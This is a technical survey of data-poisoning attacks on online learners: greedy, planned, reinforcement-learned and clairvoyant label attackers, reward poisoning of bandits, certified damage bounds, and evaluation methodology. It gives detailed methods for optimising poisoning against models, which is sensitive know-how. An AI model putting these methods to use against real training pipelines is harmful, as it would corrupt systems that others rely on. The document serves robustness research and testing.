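The planning time is also for a harder problem than label poisoning. Zhang and colleagues' attacker rewrote inputs, so a general-purpose solver had to search for a good plan under nonlinear constraints. If the attacker changes only labels and the learner is linear with squared error, all the planned parameters are linear functions of the planned actions. The total cost then has a single minimum, which the attacker finds by solving h linear equations (worked out here). This takes a computer a fraction of a second for h = 80. For neural networks, the shortcut works only for the first planned update, so a long plan again takes a lot of computation.

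One TD3 episode lasts 40,000 steps, which is 800 times the linear learner's usual relaxation time of 50 steps and allows 400 rounds of policy updates (calculated here). The learner therefore spends almost the whole episode near the steady state that the current policy produces. This suits a comparison of steady-state costs, but it gives the policy little experience with a freshly trained learner. Such experience mattered much more for Zhang and colleagues' policy, because they scored the whole 300-step attack, including the start.

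### How close TD3 came to the greedy attacker

Margiotta and colleagues compared TD3's performance during training with that of the greedy attacker. They rank the greedy attacker second only to the clairvoyant one, so TD3 did not surpass the greedy attacker even with more training.

The theory predicts this for linear learners. In the one-dimensional example with η = 0.02, C = 1 and single samples, the greedy attacker's long-run running cost is about 0.133 × E, within about 6 per cent of 0.125 × E, the lower limit for any attacker that cannot see the future. TD3's costs should fall towards the greedy attacker's level and then level off.

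This makes the linear learner a good check on a reinforcement-learning set-up. In that example E is 4, so the two costs are about 0.53 and 0.50 per step (calculated here). If a trained policy's cost settles well above 0.53, the training has not converged or the policy lacks some information it needs. If its average cost stays clearly below 0.50 over a long run, a programming error is probably giving the policy access to future data. The tester should move on to a neural network only after the set-up passes this check, because there the best achievable cost is unknown and a failed attack could mean either a weak attacker or a robust learner.

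### The loss from not knowing the distribution

Planning and reinforcement-learned attackers both depend on an estimated distribution. The limit given earlier on the resulting loss, γ × M × ε / (1 − γ)², is Proposition 5.1 of Zhang and colleagues. Here M is the largest possible running cost and ε is the error in that estimate.

The proof first compares the expected cost of one fixed policy under the true and estimated distributions of the next example. The discounted total cost lies between 0 and M/(1 − γ), so an error of ε in the distribution can change the expected future cost at any one step by at most ε times half that range. Discounting these errors and adding them up over all later steps gives a difference of at most γ × M × ε / (2(1 − γ)²) for any policy. The proof applies this limit twice, once to the best policy for the true distribution and once to the best policy for the estimate,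 which doubles it.

Theorem 5.2 replaces ε with a number of samples. Suppose the data can take N different values and the attacker estimates their probabilities by counting how often each occurs in n independent samples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

(2 × γ × M / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2^(N+1)/δ) / (2n)).

This falls with the square root of n, so halving the limit takes four times as many samples. But no attacker can lose more than M/(1 − γ), the whole range of the total, and the theorem tells us nothing until its limit is smaller than that. This requires

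n > 2 × (γ/(1 − γ))² × ln(2^(N+1)/δ).

With γ = 0.99, two possible data points and 95 per cent confidence, the theorem's limit is below the largest possible loss only if the number of samples, n, exceeds about 99,500. With a thousand possible data points, n must exceed 13.7 million. The attackers in the experiments started with 1,000 samples, which puts the limit at about ten times the largest possible loss even with two possible data points. The two thresholds and the factor of ten are this report's own calculations.

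The limit is so loose because the proof allows for the possibility, at every step, that drawing one example instead of another turns the best possible future into the worst, but a single update barely moves a slow learner. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker that estimates the average squared input from 1,000 samples is typically wrong by about 4.5 per cent. For the greedy attacker, this error has at most the same effect as setting the future weight 4.5 per cent too high or too low, and it raises the steady-state running cost by less than 0.1 per cent (calculated here).

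The theorem compares only policies that are exactly optimal for their respective distributions, so it does not cover the loss from planning just 20 steps ahead, simulating a single future or using a policy that has not finished training. It also requires bounded costs, but squared errors on normally distributed inputs are unbounded. In the abstract of the published version, Zhang and colleagues describe their analysis as concerning the regret from not knowing the true data sequence. Proposition 5.1 instead uses an attacker that knows the distribution as its benchmark, so it does not cover the additional advantage of knowing the actual sequence.

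### Learned attackers in 2026

Recent work trains attackers against another kind of online learner, the bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the rewards. Corrupting a reward resembles corrupting a label because both are feedback the learner trains on. A common measure of damage is regret, the reward the learner loses by not always choosing the best option.

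Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained attackers with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that needs no critic. The learner chose among five options 500 times, and the attacker could alter the reward the learner observed in 40 per cent of the steps on average. The attacker was penalised if the size of its changes exceeded a set limit. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each option according to how likely it is to be the best, had a regret of 8.7 without an attack. Random changes raised this to 34.2, and the attacker trained against it raised it to 94.3. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167 (calculated here).

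The trained attacker in that comparison added a fixed amount to the reward of each option and did not adapt, so it was closer to a constant attacker whose settings came from reinforcement learning. The rise from 34.2 to 94.3 shows the value of tuning, which is a reason to tune a constant attacker before using it as the baseline.

Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained an adaptive attacker, a transformer network that chose each change based on the learner's past choices and rewards. Its advantage against Thompson sampling was unclear. Regret was 104.2 ± 26.7, compared with 94.3 ± 4.8 for fixed changes after the same amount of training (95 per cent margins). Adaptation mattered much more against a learner trained to resist attackers with fixed changes. That learner's regret was 22.8 under the kind of attack it had trained on and 88.1 under the adaptive one. Someone who tests a defence against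 the same kind of attacker used to train it can therefore greatly overestimate its protection.

Some attackers now learn without reading the learner's parameters. *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Telikani and Gandomi, 2026) describes an attack on learners that use a neural network to choose among options based on a description of the situation. The attacker observes only the descriptions and the choices. It fits a substitute model to a sliding window of recent observations, refits it at regular intervals as the learner changes, and uses it to compute perturbations. Telikani and Gandomi report that the attack caused 2.8 times as much regret as other attacks. Their attacker alters inputs instead of feedback, so the figure does not apply to label poisoning, but a substitute model would be useful to a label attacker that cannot obtain a copy of the learner.

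Training against a particular learner does not guarantee the most harmful attack on it. In Sasnauskas and colleagues' results, Thompson sampling had a regret of 106.3 ± 3.8 under attackers trained against the hardened transformer, compared with 94.3 ± 3.8 under attackers trained against Thompson sampling itself. Part of the difference may arise because attackers were penalized for exceeding their budget but not prevented from doing so. Still, a tester should also try policies trained on other learners and report the worst result, which is only a lower limit on the damage a better attacker could do.

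## The clairvoyant attacker and other upper limits on damage

One way to find an upper limit on the damage is to give the attacker the entire future stream and calculate its best sequence of actions. Another is to prove a limit that holds for every attacker of a given kind.

### One optimisation over the whole stream

Before the attack starts, the clairvoyant attacker chooses its actions for all T batches together to minimise the discounted sum of running costs. The optimisation is constrained by the update rule, which determines the parameters at each step from the previous parameters and the poisoned batch.

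Margiotta and colleagues used a program called Opty to write this problem in a standard form, then solved it with IPOPT, an interior-point solver that Zhang and colleagues also used. In this form, the unknowns include the learner's parameters at every step as well as the attacker's actions, and each update is an equation linking two consecutive steps. The solver starts from a guess that may violate these equations, then repeatedly replaces them with linear approximations and improves the guess. To keep the actions within their limits, it adds a penalty that rises steeply near each limit, and weakens the penalty in stages.

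A linear learner with ten inputs and a stream of 10,000 batches gives 10,000 unknown actions and 100,000 unknown weights (calculated here). This number of unknowns is manageable because each equation involves only neighbouring steps. The clairvoyant attacker may need less computation than the planning attacker. In a 300-step attack with a horizon of 80, the planner computes 24,000 future steps, while the clairvoyant attacker computes 300 (calculated here).

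Because the problem ends at step T, the attacker's last actions are unusually weak. Changing a label at the final step adds to the attacker's cost and brings no benefit, so the best final action is zero. With a relaxation time of 50 steps and no discounting, an action taken 50 steps before the end brings at most about 64 per cent of its usual benefit (calculated here). A tester who wants the clairvoyant attacker's steady-state cost should therefore drop roughly the first and last 230 steps.

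### When the optimum is a limit

On a given stream, any realistic attacker applies some permitted sequence of actions. The clairvoyant attacker minimises the objective over all permitted sequences, including that one, so its minimum cannot be higher than the realistic attacker's objective value. This holds only if both attackers have the same stream, limits on actions and objective. A clairvoyant attacker that minimises the discounted total could still do worse than a realistic one on another measure.

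The argument also depends on finding the true minimum. If the learner is linear with squared error, the total cost is convex with a single minimum, as in the planning attacker's problem. IPOPT then finds this minimum, apart from rounding, with or without limits on the actions.

For other learners, the total cost may have several local minima, and the solver stops at whichever one it reaches from its starting guess. A realistic attacker could therefore do better than the attack the solver finds. If one does, the solver missed the optimum, but it may have missed it even if none does. Margiotta and colleagues also ran the clairvoyant attack on a perceptron, a linear function followed by an S-shaped one, where the convexity argument no longer applies. A sensible precaution is to start the solver from the greedy attacker's actions, as well as from other guesses, and keep the best sequence found.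 The result is then at least as good as the greedy attack, though still not a proven limit.

Margiotta and colleagues did not run the clairvoyant attack on their two-layer network because the problem was too far from convex. Each of thousands of successive updates multiplies parameters from different layers, so the average of two good attack plans can be a bad one. The problem's size would also have been an obstacle, since a network with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units has 1,100 weights, which makes 11 million unknowns over 10,000 steps (calculated here).

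### The value of perfect information

In decision theory, the value of perfect information is the gain from learning an uncertain outcome before making a choice. The clairvoyant attacker gets this gain but realistic attackers cannot, so its damage can be a loose upper limit on theirs even when the solver has found the true optimum.

Suppose the one-dimensional learner is at d = 0 with C = 1, a current input of 1 and an unusually high learning rate of 0.5. The next input is equally likely to be 0 or √2, and the attack ends after that step. If that input is 0, the learner's prediction and the target label are both zero, so moving the learner is pointless. All costs below were calculated for this report, are in units of E, and exclude the current step's nefarious cost.

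| Next input | Best action with foresight | Cost | Best action without foresight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| √2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Average | – | 0.33 | – | 0.40 |

The attacker without foresight makes no mistakes, but its average cost is 0.07 higher than the clairvoyant attacker's. A tester who saw only this gap might wrongly conclude that a better algorithm could close it. With a learning rate of 0.02, the gap in this example falls to 0.0002.

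The same happens in a long attack. For the one-dimensional learner with normal inputs, single samples and C = 1, the value of perfect information is roughly 0.11 × η per step when η is small. At η = 0.02 that is about 0.002, or less than 2 per cent of the running cost (calculated here). The value will be larger for short attacks, where the outcome depends on a few lucky inputs.

Margiotta and colleagues compared the actions of the greedy and clairvoyant attackers on the same stream. The greedy attacker's actions were typically larger, except where the clairvoyant attacker acted very strongly. Foresight lets an attacker act less strongly on ordinary samples and more strongly on those best suited to the attack. The learner still followed almost the same path under both attacks.

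### Changing K examples in a known stream

The attacker in Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) has the same foresight, but it can change at most K examples instead of facing a perturbation cost, so the size of a change is not penalised. Their linear classifier forces every feature into the range from −1 to 1, which makes extreme values useless. The attacker maximises either the error of the final classifier or the summed error of all classifiers produced during learning.

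Classification error is a poor objective for gradient methods because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. The usual remedy is to maximise a smooth loss on a validation set, but Wang and Chaudhuri found that this loss has local maxima at classifiers that give every input the same label. They therefore reversed the validation labels and minimised the loss on the reversed labels, so that the attacker trains the learner to predict the wrong label.

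The next task is to find out how changing each example would affect the objective. An early example influences the final weights through every later update. Wang and Chaudhuri handle this with a backward pass:

1. Run the learner through the current stream and store its weights at every step.
2. Compute how the objective changes with the final weights.
3. Go back one update at a time, multiplying by the matrix that describes how the weights after the update depend on those before it.
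4. At each step, multiply the result by the effect of that step's example on its own update.

With d features, each multiplication takes on the order of d² operations, so the pass takes O(Td²). Computing every gradient separately would repeat most of the multiplications, requiring about 200 per example on average for T = 400 (calculated here). For logistic regression, the matrix is a multiple of the identity plus a multiple of the input vector's outer product with itself, and code that uses this structure needs only O(Td) operations (worked out here). The regularisation term, which pulls the weights towards zero, is also worth checking when implementing the pass. The appendix multiplies the weights by 1 − 2λη per step, but the regulariser described for the experiments, (λ/2) × |w|², gives 1 − λη.

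To save time, Wang and Chaudhuri included only every tenth classifier in the sum. The attacker can compute the gradient of the full sum over all classifiers in a single backward pass by adding each classifier's gradient to the running result at that classifier's step (worked out here).

### Three searches for the best positions

The gradients show how to alter an example, but the attacker must also choose which examples to alter. There are about 10⁵⁵ ways to pick 40 positions out of 400 (calculated here). Wang and Chaudhuri tried three shortcuts.

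The Incremental attack computes the gradient for every example and takes one small step on the example with the largest gradient. It repeats this until it has altered K different examples or stops making progress. The attack is slow and can get stuck in local optima. If its pseudocode is followed literally, it can alter K + 1 examples, because the loop continues when the count equals K.

The Interval attack alters K consecutive examples together. It optimises them for each possible starting position and keeps the position with the best result.

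The Teach-and-Reinforce attack uses a share α of its budget on the first examples in the stream and spreads the rest evenly. With a stream of T = 400 examples, a budget of K = 40 and α = 0.5, it alters the first 20 examples and every 19th one after that. It tries α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and keeps the best value.

### What the attacks achieved

Each stream had 400 examples. The four datasets were a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, handwritten 1s and 7s from MNIST, pictures of sandals and boots from Fashion-MNIST, and emails from Spambase. Wang and Chaudhuri reduced both image datasets to 50 dimensions by random projection. The learner started from a classifier trained on separate clean data and had more than 90 per cent accuracy on the clean stream. Its learning rate was constant, decayed slowly as 1/√t, or decayed fast as 1/t. Each result is an average over eight runs.

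Incremental and Interval were the most effective attacks overall against the final classifier, and Teach-and-Reinforce was the most effective against the whole sequence of classifiers produced during learning. The attacks did a lot of damage on every dataset except the Gaussian mixture. The final classifier was easier to attack than the whole sequence, and the learner with the fast-decaying learning rate was the most vulnerable.

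The best positions depended on both the objective and the learning rate. In the table, α is the value that Teach-and-Reinforce chose most often.

| Learning rate | Final classifier: Incremental and Interval | Final classifier: α | All classifiers: Incremental | All classifiers: Interval | All classifiers: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast decay | start | 0.75 | start | start | 0.75 |
| Slow decay | end | 0 | start or spread out | start | 0 or 0.75 |
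| Constant | end | 0 | start or spread out | start | 0.25 or 0.75 |

Where two entries appear, the changes came at the start of the stream for the Gaussian mixture and Spambase (α = 0.75) and were more spread out for the two image datasets (the lower α). Teach-and-Reinforce has no setting that concentrates changes at the end of the stream, which probably explains why it used an even spread (α = 0) and did worse on the final classifier.

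A decaying learning rate gives early examples larger updates, but every later update pulls the weights back and erodes the effect of earlier ones. At a constant rate only the erosion matters, so the last examples have the most influence on the final classifier. With slow decay, the first update is 20 times as large as the last, and the last examples still have more influence if the pull-back, per unit of learning rate, exceeds about 0.8. Regularisation supplies 0.4 and the loss itself adds more. With fast decay, the first update is 400 times as large as the last, and the pull-back would have to exceed 4. These figures are calculated here for the initial rate of 0.1 used on three of the datasets. If the attack is judged on every classifier in the stream and not only the final one, early changes have the further advantage of harming more of them.

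Wang and Chaudhuri suspected that learners are most vulnerable when a few examples largely determine a classifier. They suggested averaging the weights from the second half of training so far, but left open how robust that method is.

### The weaker baselines

Two simpler attackers did worse than the best online attack. The offline attacker computed K harmful examples with a method designed for fixed datasets and put them at random positions. The label-flip attacker reversed the labels of the first K examples, the last K or a random K, and Wang and Chaudhuri reported whichever choice did the most damage.

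They concluded that simple label flipping is not enough. The comparison is weaker evidence about label attacks in general, because the baseline chose positions by a fixed rule, without considering which examples would do the most harm. The baseline also had fewer options than the feature attacker, which could negate an example's features and so have the same effect on this learner as flipping its label. Even perfectly chosen flips therefore could not beat the best feature attack (worked out here).

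These results are not upper limits on the damage that an attacker who knows the entire stream could do. All three searches use gradient ascent on a problem with many local optima, and two of them try only a few patterns of positions, so the best possible attack could be considerably worse for the learner.

### Defences that put the target out of reach

The follow-up paper *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) gives some true limits for learners that discard any example outside a permitted set. The attacker adds examples instead of replacing them, and tries to make the learner reach particular target weights.

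If the filter limits only the length of the input vector, an attacker can quickly move the learner to the target by repeatedly adding examples that point from the current weights to the target. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. For other filters, Wang and colleagues proved that no number of added examples can take the learner to the target. With logistic loss, each update adds a positive multiple of label × input, so the learner's total movement is a positive multiple of a weighted average of permitted vectors. If all those vectors lie in a convex set that contains nothing in the direction of the target, no average of them can point in that direction either. This rules out only one exact target, so the learner might still end up at other harmful weights.

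Two of their examples show how much the limit depends on the task. The attacker in both may add one example for every ten clean ones. If the inputs are only 1 and −1 and the label is the sign, the attacker cannot cause errors on more than 10 per cent of the clean examples. If each input instead has a single non-zero entry among 10,000, the attacker can, with probability above 0.99, cause errors on at least half of the first million clean examples. Each clean example repairs the whole classifier in the first task but only one of 10,000 weights in the second.

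In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the 2018 attack usually did the most damage to the final classifier. For attacks on the whole sequence, they judged that existing methods either needed too much computation for long, high-dimensional streams or depended too much on knowing the stream. They instead ran a final-classifier attack from the learner's current weights whenever the attacker had a turn.

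### A certificate for every adaptive attacker

Bose and colleagues (2025) derived a limit on damage that doesn't require knowing the stream. It covers every attacker of the kind described earlier, who supplies a random share ε of the examples, choosing them from a permitted set.

An attack can be described by how often each situation occurs in the long run, rather than step by step. Suppose the learner could have only three parameter values and the attacker only two possible examples. Six frequencies would then describe an attack, one for each pair of parameter value and example. The average damage is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The frequencies must add up to 1, and the learner must enter each parameter value as often as it leaves it. Maximising the damage under these constraints is a linear program. Real parameters vary continuously, so the real program has infinitely many unknowns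 and a computer can't solve it directly.

Every linear program has a dual, a second problem in which each constraint receives a price. Here the prices form a function λ(θ) of the parameters θ. For any choice of λ, the average damage is at most the limit introduced with the greedy attacker (Theorem 1 of the paper), which is the largest value, over all parameters and permitted examples, of

damage at θ + expected λ after the next update − λ(θ).

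Under certain technical conditions, the limit from the best λ equals the damage done by the best possible attack. Bose and colleagues restricted λ to quadratic functions, which a computer can search efficiently.

### A worked example: estimating a mean

Suppose a learner estimates the mean of a stream with true mean 0 and variance 1. At each step it moves its estimate θ a fraction η of the way towards the new example. With probability ε the example comes from the attacker, who may choose any value between −R and R. The damage is the squared error, θ².

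With λ(θ) = Aθ², the worst example is R or −R, whichever has the same sign as θ. Maximising over θ as well gives the limit

(Aη(1 − η)εR)² / (Aη(2 − η) − 1) + Aη² × (εR² + 1 − ε),

which holds for any A above 1/(η(2 − η)). The tester then chooses the A that makes it smallest. The table compares this limit with an attacker that always supplies R, for ε = 0.1 and R = 10. The formula and all figures were worked out here from Theorem 1.

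| Learning rate η | Damage without attack | Damage if the attacker always supplies 10 | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.52 | 1.87 |

At the lower learning rate, the simple attack comes within 5 per cent of the limit, so a cleverer attack could do little more damage. As η shrinks, the simple attack's damage and the limit both approach (εR)², which is 1 here. Halving ε, the attacker's share of the examples, therefore cuts the damage to a quarter. At η = 0.1, the estimate sometimes falls below zero by chance. An adaptive attacker would then supply a label of −10, so the worst possible damage is between 1.52 and 1.87.

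Theorem 2, the paper's general formula for this problem, contains a sign error. In the lower right block of the matrix D, the multiplier ν for the limit on the attacker's examples has a minus sign but should have a plus sign. As printed, the conditions contradict each other, so no certificate exists.

### What the certificate experiments covered

In the mean-estimation experiments, the data had 20 dimensions and the learner could defend itself by adding random noise to its updates. Bose and colleagues chose the shape of the noise using 10 random distributions, tested it on 50 others and reported that it clearly outperformed no defence. This is hard to reconcile with their own bound, because noise can only raise the upper limit on damage. An attacker who sees the data and the parameters could also work out the noise and act as if it were absent, so the noise would only add to the error (this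 report's derivation). The reported benefit may therefore come from a weakness in the simulated attacker.

The classification experiments are more informative. They used pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 30 features per image from a pretrained network, and an attacker that supplied 1 to 5 per cent of the examples. Bose and colleagues chose among 25 combinations of five learning rates and five regularisation strengths using other pairs of classes. For the test on 1s and 7s, for instance, they tuned the learner on pairs such as 4 and 9. They then ran three attacks, one that took a single large gradient step, one that took several small steps and one that flipped labels. The damage from all three stayed below the certified limit at every poisoning rate.

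The test was repeated on HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings used to train language models to be helpful. The learner predicted ratings of helpfulness and correctness from 30 text features. Learners with badly chosen settings had high certified limits on damage, and the actual attacks also damaged them more, so the certificate helped identify fragile settings before an attack.

These limits apply to the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so a limit of 0.3 means that the error rate cannot exceed 30 per cent. A limit above 1 gives no information about the error rate. Regularisation alone keeps the hinge loss at or below 1 + 1/σ, where σ is the regularisation strength. This bound is about 18 at the strongest setting tested and 334 at the weakest (calculated here), so a useful certificate has to be far lower. Bose and colleagues replaced yes-or-no variables with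 fractions to make the calculation manageable, which makes the limit looser.

Other certificates cover learners that this method does not. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin et al. (2025) compute a set that contains all the parameters a poisoned training run could reach, then bound the model's worst performance over that set. Their method works for any gradient-based learner, and they tested it on energy consumption, medical imaging and autonomous driving data. Bose and colleagues group it with methods for attackers who do not adapt during training.

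### Reading an attack, an optimum and a certificate together

| Result | What it proves | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | At least this much damage is possible | The streams and learner tested |
| True clairvoyant optimum | No attacker with the same powers and objective can do better | One stream, or the average over the streams solved |
| Certificate | No attacker in the class can do more damage on average | Every long stream from the assumed distribution |

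The damage an attack causes is a lower bound on the worst case, and a certificate gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are close, as in the mean-estimation example at η = 0.01, the tester can stop looking for stronger attacks. A large gap means that either the attacks are weak or the proof is loose, and the tester cannot tell which from the bounds alone.

The clairvoyant optimum depends on the stream. In the earlier example with two possible next inputs, the best achievable cost was 0 on one stream and 0.67 on the other. A tester should therefore compute the optimum on many streams and compare averages, or compare each attacker with the optimum on the same stream.

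The certificate also covers some label attackers, even though Bose and colleagues let their attacker choose whole examples. The limit still holds if chance decides which examples the attacker can relabel and every relabelled example lies in the permitted set, but it may be loose because the label attacker has fewer options. It does not hold for an attacker who sees the whole stream and picks the most useful 5 per cent to relabel. The proof requires the clean examples to follow the original distribution, and those left after such a selection would not (worked out here). The dishonest crowd workers described earlier are covered if they receive their images at random, but not if they can choose which to label.

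## Running a fair comparison: scores, tuning and computing cost

An attack can look stronger than its rivals because its designer tuned it on the test data, gave it more computing time or chose a score that favoured it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes inconsistent metrics and computing budgets in tests of attacks that alter the inputs of trained classifiers, as well as faulty implementations of published attacks. On a scale where 100 per cent matches the best known result, one attack scored 90.9 per cent in one software library and 26 per cent in another. Comparisons of label attackers are open to the same errors.

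### The procedure

1. Train the learner on clean data until its error stops falling, and save its parameters.
2. Tune each attacker on simulated streams drawn from samples that predate the attack, then fix its settings.
3. Draw new streams for the test. Start every attacker from the saved parameters and run it on the same streams, together with no attack and, where possible, the clairvoyant attacker.
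4. Score every attacker on the same steps.
5. Repeat over many streams and report the spread as well as the mean.

Tuning and test streams must be separate. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best settings can depend strongly on the random seed used for tuning. They recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, and an equal tuning budget for every method. One simple safeguard, described in *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to add 100,000 to every tuning seed.

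Tuning and test streams drawn from one small dataset can share many examples, even if their seeds differ. Zhang and colleagues sampled their streams with replacement. Their banknote dataset has 1,372 examples, so an attacker with 1,000 earlier draws has already seen about 52 per cent of them (calculated here). A stricter test would reserve separate examples for tuning.

Running attackers on the same stream makes small differences between them easier to detect. Against the one-dimensional learner with C = 1, a constant action of 0.45 has a steady-state running cost 0.0025 higher than a constant action of 0.5, in units of E. Over 1,000 steps, the standard error of that difference is 0.001 on a shared stream and 0.009 on separate streams (calculated here).

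Margiotta and colleagues used ten streams of 100,000 batches and averaged only the last 1,000 steps of each, which is a sensible precaution for slow networks. For a linear learner with a relaxation time of 50 steps, a tester could drop the first 500 steps and average the rest, cutting the standard error roughly tenfold (calculated here).

The standard deviation shows how much results vary between streams, while a confidence interval shows how precisely the test measures the mean. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports means and standard deviations over five seeds, a common choice. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.24 standard deviations either side of the mean with five runs, and 0.72 with ten (calculated here). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) ran five algorithms 100 times each and found that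 rankings based on a handful of runs could be wrong.

A single run is not enough to show whether poisoning more labels does more harm. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, used one fixed seed. Randomly flipping 5 per cent of the labels lowered a random forest's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by 0.7 percentage points, but flipping 20 per cent lowered it by only 0.2.

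The tester should also vary the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tried to make an image classifier mislabel particular test images. The average success rate was 78.94 per cent, but the attack succeeded in every trial for 58.67 per cent of the cases and in fewer than 40 per cent of trials for 17.44 per cent of them.

### What each score misses

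| Score | How to compute it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cumulative cost | Add up the running costs, each multiplied by its discount | Most of what happens late in a long attack |
| Steady-state running cost | Average the running cost after the learner has settled | How long the attacker took to get there, and at what cost |
| Relative distance d | Compare the learner's predictions with the clean labels | The cost of the label changes, and the direction of movement |
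| Accuracy | Count correct predictions on clean test data | Movement that crosses no decision threshold, and damage confined to a few inputs |
| Share of labels changed | Count poisoned labels that differ from clean ones | The size of each change, and which labels the attacker chose |

The average of d over a run can also exceed the d of the average learner, because fluctuations in any direction add to the distance. Margiotta and colleagues note that the two can differ. Their formulas give the d of the average learner, while their simulations give the average d, so a small mismatch between formula and simulation doesn't necessarily mean there is a bug.

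Accuracy is particularly weak evidence when the attacker wants only a few wrong answers. If the target function differs from the clean one on 1 per cent of inputs, a learner that has reached the target is still 99 per cent accurate. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when one class dominates. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) therefore also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for uninformative ones. On a dataset of colleges with 73 per cent of examples in one class, the paper's stronger attacks pushed the coefficient close to zero.

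For graded labels, the share of labels changed depends on what counts as a change. For example, when the target reverses every label, the greedy attacker on single samples at C = 1 changes practically all labels by the linear formula. On a grid of actions with steps of 0.1, small actions round to zero and it changes about 65 per cent. It reverses the sign of only about 16 per cent. A constant attacker with an action of 0.4 changes every label but reverses none (all figures calculated here). The average squared action is a better summary because it determines the perturbation cost.

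When an attacker flips whole labels, the share of labels flipped is well defined, but it does not predict the damage. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments on MNIST, randomly flipping 20 per cent of the labels lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 7 points and a random forest's by less than 1.

### How accuracy can mislead

If the target reverses every label, a linear learner's accuracy drops sharply when d passes 0.5. The table compares the constant and greedy attackers on single samples. All entries were calculated for this report using the steady-state formulas for small learning rates.

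| Cost of action C | Attacker | Relative distance d | Accuracy | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Constant | 0.67 | 0 | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | Greedy | 0.86 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 2 | Constant | 0.33 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 2 | Greedy | 0.60 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 4 | Constant | 0.20 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 4 | Greedy | 0.43 | 1 | 0.286 |

At C = 0.5 the attackers tie on accuracy, although the greedy one has less than half the running cost. At C = 2, judged by accuracy, one attack appears to succeed completely and the other to fail, while their running costs differ by 40 per cent. At C = 4 they tie on accuracy again. A tester who reports accuracy at one value of C could conclude either that the attackers are equally effective or that only one works, so it is better to report the value of C at which each attacker makes accuracy collapse.

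Real learners fluctuate, so their average accuracy changes gradually around the threshold instead of jumping. In the one-dimensional example with η = 0.02 and C = 2, the greedy attacker holds d at about 0.57 on average, but d is below 0.5 roughly a tenth of the time (calculated here), so the learner's average accuracy is about 0.1 instead of zero.

The definition of accuracy in Margiotta and colleagues' paper also needs correcting. It averages half the sum of the signs of the learner's output and the clean label. A correct negative prediction therefore scores −1, so when inputs are symmetric around zero, the average is zero for every linear learner. Taking the absolute value of the half-sum before averaging fixes this (worked out here).

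### How the discount changes the ranking

With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 steps of an endless attack carry 63 per cent of the total weight. An attacker that moves the learner quickly therefore scores better on a discounted total, but its speed does not affect a steady-state average.

For example, two attackers might target a linear learner with very large batches, a relaxation time of 50 steps and C = 0.1. One applies the best constant action, 0.909, throughout. The other applies an action of 2 for 30 steps, which brings the learner to d = 0.91, and then drops to 0.8.

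| Attacker | Steady-state running cost | Discounted total, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.500 | 50.0 |
| 0.909 throughout | 0.045 | 15.7 |
| 2 for 30 steps, then 0.8 | 0.052 | 13.3 |

The fast starter is 14 per cent worse in the steady state but 15 per cent better on the discounted total (both calculated here). The discounted total suits a short attack or a learner that its owner will soon replace, and the steady-state cost suits an attack that can last as long as the learner runs.

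### A normalised score

Papers define the running cost differently, and in Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression experiments it can even be negative, which makes percentage differences meaningless. A better summary is the share of the available gap that an attacker closes:

share closed = (cost of no attack − attacker's cost) / (cost of no attack − clairvoyant attacker's cost).

An attacker that changes nothing scores 0, and one that matches the clairvoyant attacker scores 1. A negative score means attacking was worse than doing nothing. Adding a constant to every cost, or multiplying every cost by the same positive number, leaves the score unchanged.

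Similar scores exist elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues rescale game scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) scores attacks on trained classifiers by how much of the best known reduction in accuracy they achieve over a range of perturbation sizes. The best known reduction combines the best result of any tested attack on each input, so it is not a proven optimum.

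The score still depends on C. On single samples and at small learning rates, where the greedy and clairvoyant attackers have almost the same steady-state cost, the constant attacker closes 94 per cent of the gap at C = 0.1, 67 per cent at C = 1 and 39 per cent at C = 10 (calculated here). Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found a similar problem with ranking defences at one perturbation size: changing the size moved 17 defences for CIFAR-10 classifiers by at least five places. Testers should plot the share of the gap closed against C.

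If the solver found only a local optimum for the clairvoyant attacker, the denominator is too small, so every score is too high and some may exceed 1. Proving that an attack is optimal is difficult even for small models, as the results of Costa and colleagues show. They searched locally from five random starts, then used a global solver to bound the damage any attack could do. A zero gap between that bound and the damage from their best attack would have proved the attack optimal. For neural networks, the best attack found can replace the clairvoyant one, provided the tester labels the score accordingly and recalculates it when someone finds a better attack.

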